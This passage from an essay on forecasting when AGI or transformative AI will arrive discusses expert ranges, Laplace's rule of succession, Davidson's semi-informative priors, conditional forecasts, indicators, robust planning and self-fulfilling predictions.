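He also argues that experts' ranges are wide, even those of people known for predicting early dates. Kokotajlo's most likely year for AI that at least matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2028 and his median was 2030, but his 80% interval ran from 2027 to after 2050. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Broad Timelines* added that Kokotajlo's interval for superintelligence ended in 2195 and Lifland's in 2165.

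Disagreement alone doesn't justify a wide range, since people disagree about many well-established facts. It also matters whether the two sides have equally good evidence and have used it equally well. If one expert gives AGI a 60% chance by 2032 and another gives it 10%, a forecaster who trusts them equally should say 35%, but one with good reason to trust the first four times as much should say 50%. Another commenter on the Forum gave AI an even chance of fully automating AI research within five years. Deferring to other experts made this commenter's range a little wider and the median later, but it also raised the chance of very early dates, so it made little difference overall. The experts' own wide ranges seem a better reason for a forecaster to be uncertain than their disagreement, because relying on them doesn't require treating everyone as equally reliable.

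A very wide interval is also hard to prove wrong. In 1972, the statistician Robert Winkler proposed a score that discourages forecasters from widening their intervals just to be safe. For an 80% interval, the score is the interval's width plus ten times the distance by which the outcome misses it, and lower is better. Ord's interval would score 97 if transformative AI arrived anywhere inside it. An interval of 5 to 25 years would score 20 if it held the outcome. Even with the penalty for a miss, it would score better than Ord's unless transformative AI took more than about 33 years.

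Part of the width of Ord's forecast comes from its vague target. He gives three examples of the changes he means: AI that could take over, AI that makes half of all people permanently unemployable, and AI that doubles the rate of technological progress. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of *Broad Timelines* thought these could happen years apart and would need separate forecasts. Ord replied to a similar complaint on the Forum that if he forecast something precise, such as AI able to do 99% of remote jobs, the date would depend on the last few jobs, some of which people might keep for legal reasons. He wants to know how long people have to prepare. A vague target is reasonable for that purpose, but it means nobody will be able to score his forecast cleanly.

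Ord objects to summarizing a range like this with a single year, since most people would take "2030" to mean some time between 2029 and 2031. He instead divides Kokotajlo's forecast into American presidential terms, which gives a 28% chance in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later.

### What seventy years of failure imply

AGI has never happened, so its base rate cannot be a simple share of past successes. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace dealt with a similar problem when he asked how likely the sun was to rise tomorrow, given only that it had risen every day so far. He assumed that the chance of success on each trial was fixed but unknown, and that every value from 0 to 1 was equally likely at the start. On that assumption, after n failures in a row the chance that the next trial also fails is (n + 1)/(n + 2). The chance that the next k trials all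 fail is a product in which most terms cancel:

(n + 1)/(n + 2) × (n + 2)/(n + 3) × … × (n + k)/(n + k + 1) = (n + 1)/(n + k + 1)

The chance of at least one success is therefore

k/(n + k + 1)

If each year since the Dartmouth workshop of 1956 counts as a failed trial, there have been 70 failures, and Laplace's rule of succession gives a 10/81, or 12%, chance of AGI in the next ten years.

The same rule and the same history give different answers if a trial is something other than a year. Suppose total research effort has doubled ten times since 1956 and will double five more times in the next ten years. If each doubling is a trial, the chance is 5/16, or 31%. If each year of one researcher's work is a trial, the chance is about 97%, because after five more doublings, 31 of every 32 researcher-years will have come from the coming decade.

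Laplace's rule also starts with implausibly high probabilities. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) points out that, at the time of the Dartmouth workshop, the rule would have implied a 50% chance of AGI within a year and a 91% chance within ten years.

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, tried to repair this for a demanding kind of AGI, programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human and at no greater cost. He replaced the 50% with a first-year chance based on how often people had succeeded at comparably ambitious projects. If that chance is 1/X, then with his preferred setting for how quickly to learn from failure, the chance over the next k years is

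k/(X + n + k − 1)

Laplace's rule is the case where X is 2. Davidson's central choice was 300. With 64 years of failure by 2020, the chance of AGI by 2036 was 16/379, or 4%, compared with 20% under Laplace's rule. He then repeated the calculation with other kinds of trial:

| What counts as a trial | Low estimate | Central estimate | High estimate | High estimate, counting from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
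| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| A fixed percentage rise in total researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| A fixed percentage rise in the compute used for the largest AI systems | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

The central estimate nearly quadruples between the first row and the last because Davidson expected compute to grow quickly, which would mean many trials in a few years. He combined the three kinds of trial, with some weight on AGI being impossible, and got 8%, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%. He set the weights by intuition.

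His calculation shows that the long record of failure is weak evidence against AGI. In the calendar-year version, 64 failed years lower the yearly chance only from 1 in 300 to 1 in 364. People who think AGI is very unlikely in the near future therefore need another reason, such as believing that the problem was always going to take many centuries.

Davidson argues that the trials in his semi-informative priors method don't have to be real, because they are only a way of spreading probability over how much time, labour or compute AGI will need. This answers a reader of LessWrong's copy of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, who called the method useless because a "first trial" for AGI is not clear-cut. But the chance of success on the first trial is still largely a guess, and it affects the result more than any other input. Davidson also deliberately left out what AI systems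 can do and intended the result as a starting point, so anyone who uses it now has to revise it to account for everything language models have done since.

### Saying what a forecast depends on

The AI Futures Project's condition, that progress is as fast as is technically feasible, leaves out pauses, laws, wars and failures of investment. A forecast that is "all things considered" allows for them. The two kinds of forecast are related by a weighted average. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 60% chance by 2032 if nothing slows the technology down and a 20% chance if something does, and thinks a serious slowdown is 30% likely. All things considered, the chance is

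0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.48

Another forecaster might agree about the technology but think a slowdown 60% likely, and so give an overall forecast of 36%. Separating the two parts shows that these forecasters disagree about politics and money. It also lets each of them defer to experts on the part they know less about.

People often confuse the two kinds of forecast. Many readers took *AI 2027* as a prediction for 2027, although by the time it came out Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and Lifland's 2031. One of the scenario's writers explained on the Forum that changing the date of a nearly finished draft after Kokotajlo's median moved would have taken a lot of work. A reader suggested instead that the story left out delays that the medians included. Someone who lists every step of a project might arrive at four months yet expect it to take six, because something unexpected usually goes wrong.

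A conditional forecast can't be scored if its condition fails, so a forecaster who turns out wrong may be tempted to claim that it failed. Strictly speaking, OpenAI's 11-day pause in 2026 already broke the AI Futures Project's condition. Forecasters can prevent such disputes by defining the condition precisely beforehand, for example that no leading laboratory pauses for more than two months.

Conditional forecasts can also mislead people who use them to choose a policy. Sarma and colleagues want forecasters to say how timelines would change under different investment or diplomatic choices, because officials can't learn from a bare 20% whether anything they do would change it. But a forecast that assumes a policy doesn't estimate the policy's effect. Suppose progress is equally likely to be fast or slow, and governments restrict AI 60% of the time if it is fast and 10% of the time if it is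 slow. With fast progress, restrictions cut the chance of AGI by 2035 from 70% to 50%. With slow progress, they cut it from 10% to 5%. A well-calibrated forecaster would then give a 44% chance of AGI by 2035 if governments restrict AI and 28% if they don't. The forecast is higher with restrictions, even though they reduce the chance in both cases, because governments mostly restrict AI when progress is fast.

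### Indicators, and plans that suit several dates

People can decide in advance which events would change their minds, rather than trying to settle the date now. A good indicator is an event that is much more likely in one future than in the others. Suppose an official thinks there is a 20% chance of transformative AI within five years. She picks a sign that has an 80% chance of appearing in the next year if transformative AI is that close, and a 20% chance if it isn't. She should raise her estimate to 50% if the sign appears and lower it to about 6% if it doesn't.

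Sarma and colleagues suggest two such triggers. They say planners should reconsider late dates if AI systems can complete software projects lasting several weeks on their own, or if AI has substantially automated more than half of AI research. Both are hard to observe. METR's early-2026 tests could not reliably measure tasks that long, and mainly the companies know what share of their research AI does. Anthropic has published the share that Claude "leads", but leading a task may not be the same as automating it.

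Indicators can also become less informative over time. On MMLU, a test of academic subjects, GPT-3 scored about 43% in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023. Many leading models have since scored in the high 80s, so their scores hardly distinguish them. It helps to track several kinds of evidence that would not all fail for the same reason. For example, the 2026 survey that the AI Futures Project designed with AI Digest covers benchmarks, revenue, how much AI speeds up programmers, and public opinion.

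Plans can also be chosen so that they don't depend much on the date. The values in this table are invented:

| Plan | Value if transformative AI arrives within five years | Value if it takes longer |
|---|---|---|
| A quick project for today's systems | 10 | 2 |
| A ten-year research programme | 0 | 10 |
| Training people who can work on either | 7 | 7 |

Training people has the highest expected value if the chance of arrival within five years is anywhere between 30% and 62.5%, so someone whose estimate falls in that range doesn't need a more exact probability to choose it. Ord puts the chance at about 20%, where the ten-year programme does best, with an expected value of 8. He makes the same kind of calculation about writing a book, which he thinks takes about five years to have an effect. With a 20% chance of being too late, the book keeps 80% of its expected value.

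Wiblin (2026), in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, quotes one of Ord's examples of an idea that takes time. When the United States and the Soviet Union wanted to cut their nuclear bomber fleets, somebody eventually thought of sawing the planes in half so that the other side's spy planes could see they were destroyed. The commenter who expects automated AI research soon would still have most people do work that assumes AI arrives early. They think this work does more good and remains useful if AI arrives late, while work that assumes a late arrival often doesn't help if AI arrives early.

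Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments invest in things that would be useful whether transformative AI arrives in 2030 or 2050, such as technical expertise, the ability to test AI systems, and forums for international coordination. Strict safety rules in the near term make sense mainly if transformative AI arrives early, and waiting to help displaced workers makes sense mainly if it arrives late. Even governments that wait need to start preparing early, because retraining programmes and better unemployment insurance take years to set up. But preparing for everything is expensive, and a small chance of catastrophe can be used to justify almost any precaution. Once the date is known, a plan that suits every date will also usually look worse than one made for that date.

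### Forecasts that change what they predict

Gordon Moore's forecast about chips became a target for the chip industry. Sarma and colleagues quote him calling it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because every company knew it would fall behind if it didn't keep up with the trend. In 1994 the Semiconductor Industry Association used the trend as the baseline for a shared technology plan, which helped companies, investors and governments coordinate their spending. The trend was regular partly because companies kept assigning more researchers to it. But a target can't remove physical limits, and by 2015 Intel's chief executive said the company's doublings were taking closer to two and a half years than two.

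The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed in "The Predictability of Social Events" (1954) that a public forecast can be reliably correct even if it changes the outcome. Herbert Simon made a similar argument about election forecasts in the same year.

Suppose everyone believes a forecaster who announces that AGI is x years away. If forecasts of early AGI attract money and talent, the real wait might be 4 + x/2 years. If they alarm people into slowing AI down, it might be 12 − x/2 years.

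| Years announced | Real wait if early forecasts attract money | Real wait if early forecasts cause alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 10 |
| 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 12 | 10 | 6 |

In both cases, only an announcement of 8 comes true. A forecaster who announces 4 is wrong either way, although the announcement brings AGI forward in one case and delays it in the other.

Grunberg and Modigliani's result is more general. Suppose the real wait always lies between 0 and 20 years, and a small change in the announced wait never makes the real wait jump. If the forecaster announces 0, the real wait is at least that long, and if she announces 20, it is at most that long. So there must be some announcement from 0 to 20 that equals the real wait that follows it.

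If the outcome jumps as the forecast changes, there may be no correct forecast. Suppose governments would halt AI if the forecast were under six years, delaying AGI to 12 years, but would otherwise do nothing, so that it took five. Announcing five years would then make AGI take 12, and announcing 12 would make it take five. There can also be more than one correct forecast. Suppose investors would fund rapid research if the forecast were under ten years, bringing AGI in five, and would otherwise lose interest, so that it took 15. Then a forecast of either five or 15 years would come true if people believed it.

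The theorem shows that a correct forecast can exist but not how to find it. AI companies and governments hear many conflicting forecasts at once, and nobody knows how much they react to them.

### Does believing in AGI bring it about?

Fisher and Severini, political scientists at Georgetown University, argue that if AGI does become inevitable, it will largely be because enough powerful competitors came to believe that it was. They trace the idea to Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist who argued in a 1993 paper for NASA that people would do anything to be first to build superintelligent machines. They conclude that admitting how uncertain AGI is would leave governments and others more room to shape it.

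They also argue that confidence in AGI depends on beliefs about history that no experiment can settle. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams, extrapolating from the growth of coal production, predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. Sceptics have made similar mistakes. Theodore Modis, who prefers S-shaped curves, fitted one to internet use and expected use to level off at about 72%, but about 92% of Americans are now online.

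One objection is that belief in early AGI may be an excuse for building it rather than the cause. In the LessWrong discussion of Ord's essay, one commenter thought that companies such as Anthropic use the prospect of early AGI to justify building it themselves. Another replied that these companies exist to build AGI and would do so whatever reasons they gave. But the companies need outside money, and the first commenter pointed out that the belief may persuade funders.

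Belief also cannot make research succeed. In the example where early forecasts attract money, AGI takes four years even if the forecaster announces that it will arrive immediately. Investors were confident about expert systems in the 1980s, and an AI winter followed anyway. Belief in fast progress does not always speed AI up, either. Amodei called for a slowdown in 2026 because he thought AI was advancing very quickly.

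Fisher and Severini probably ask too much of people who expect AGI soon when they say such people must show that technology will keep progressing exponentially. Progress only has to last long enough to reach human level, and could level off soon afterwards. They do accept that a forecast that AGI is likely is easier to defend than a forecast that it is certain.

The claim about competition is plausible but difficult to test. Since ChatGPT's release, investors' confidence has risen along with what the models can do and what customers pay for them, so it is hard to tell how much of the spending would have happened without those results.
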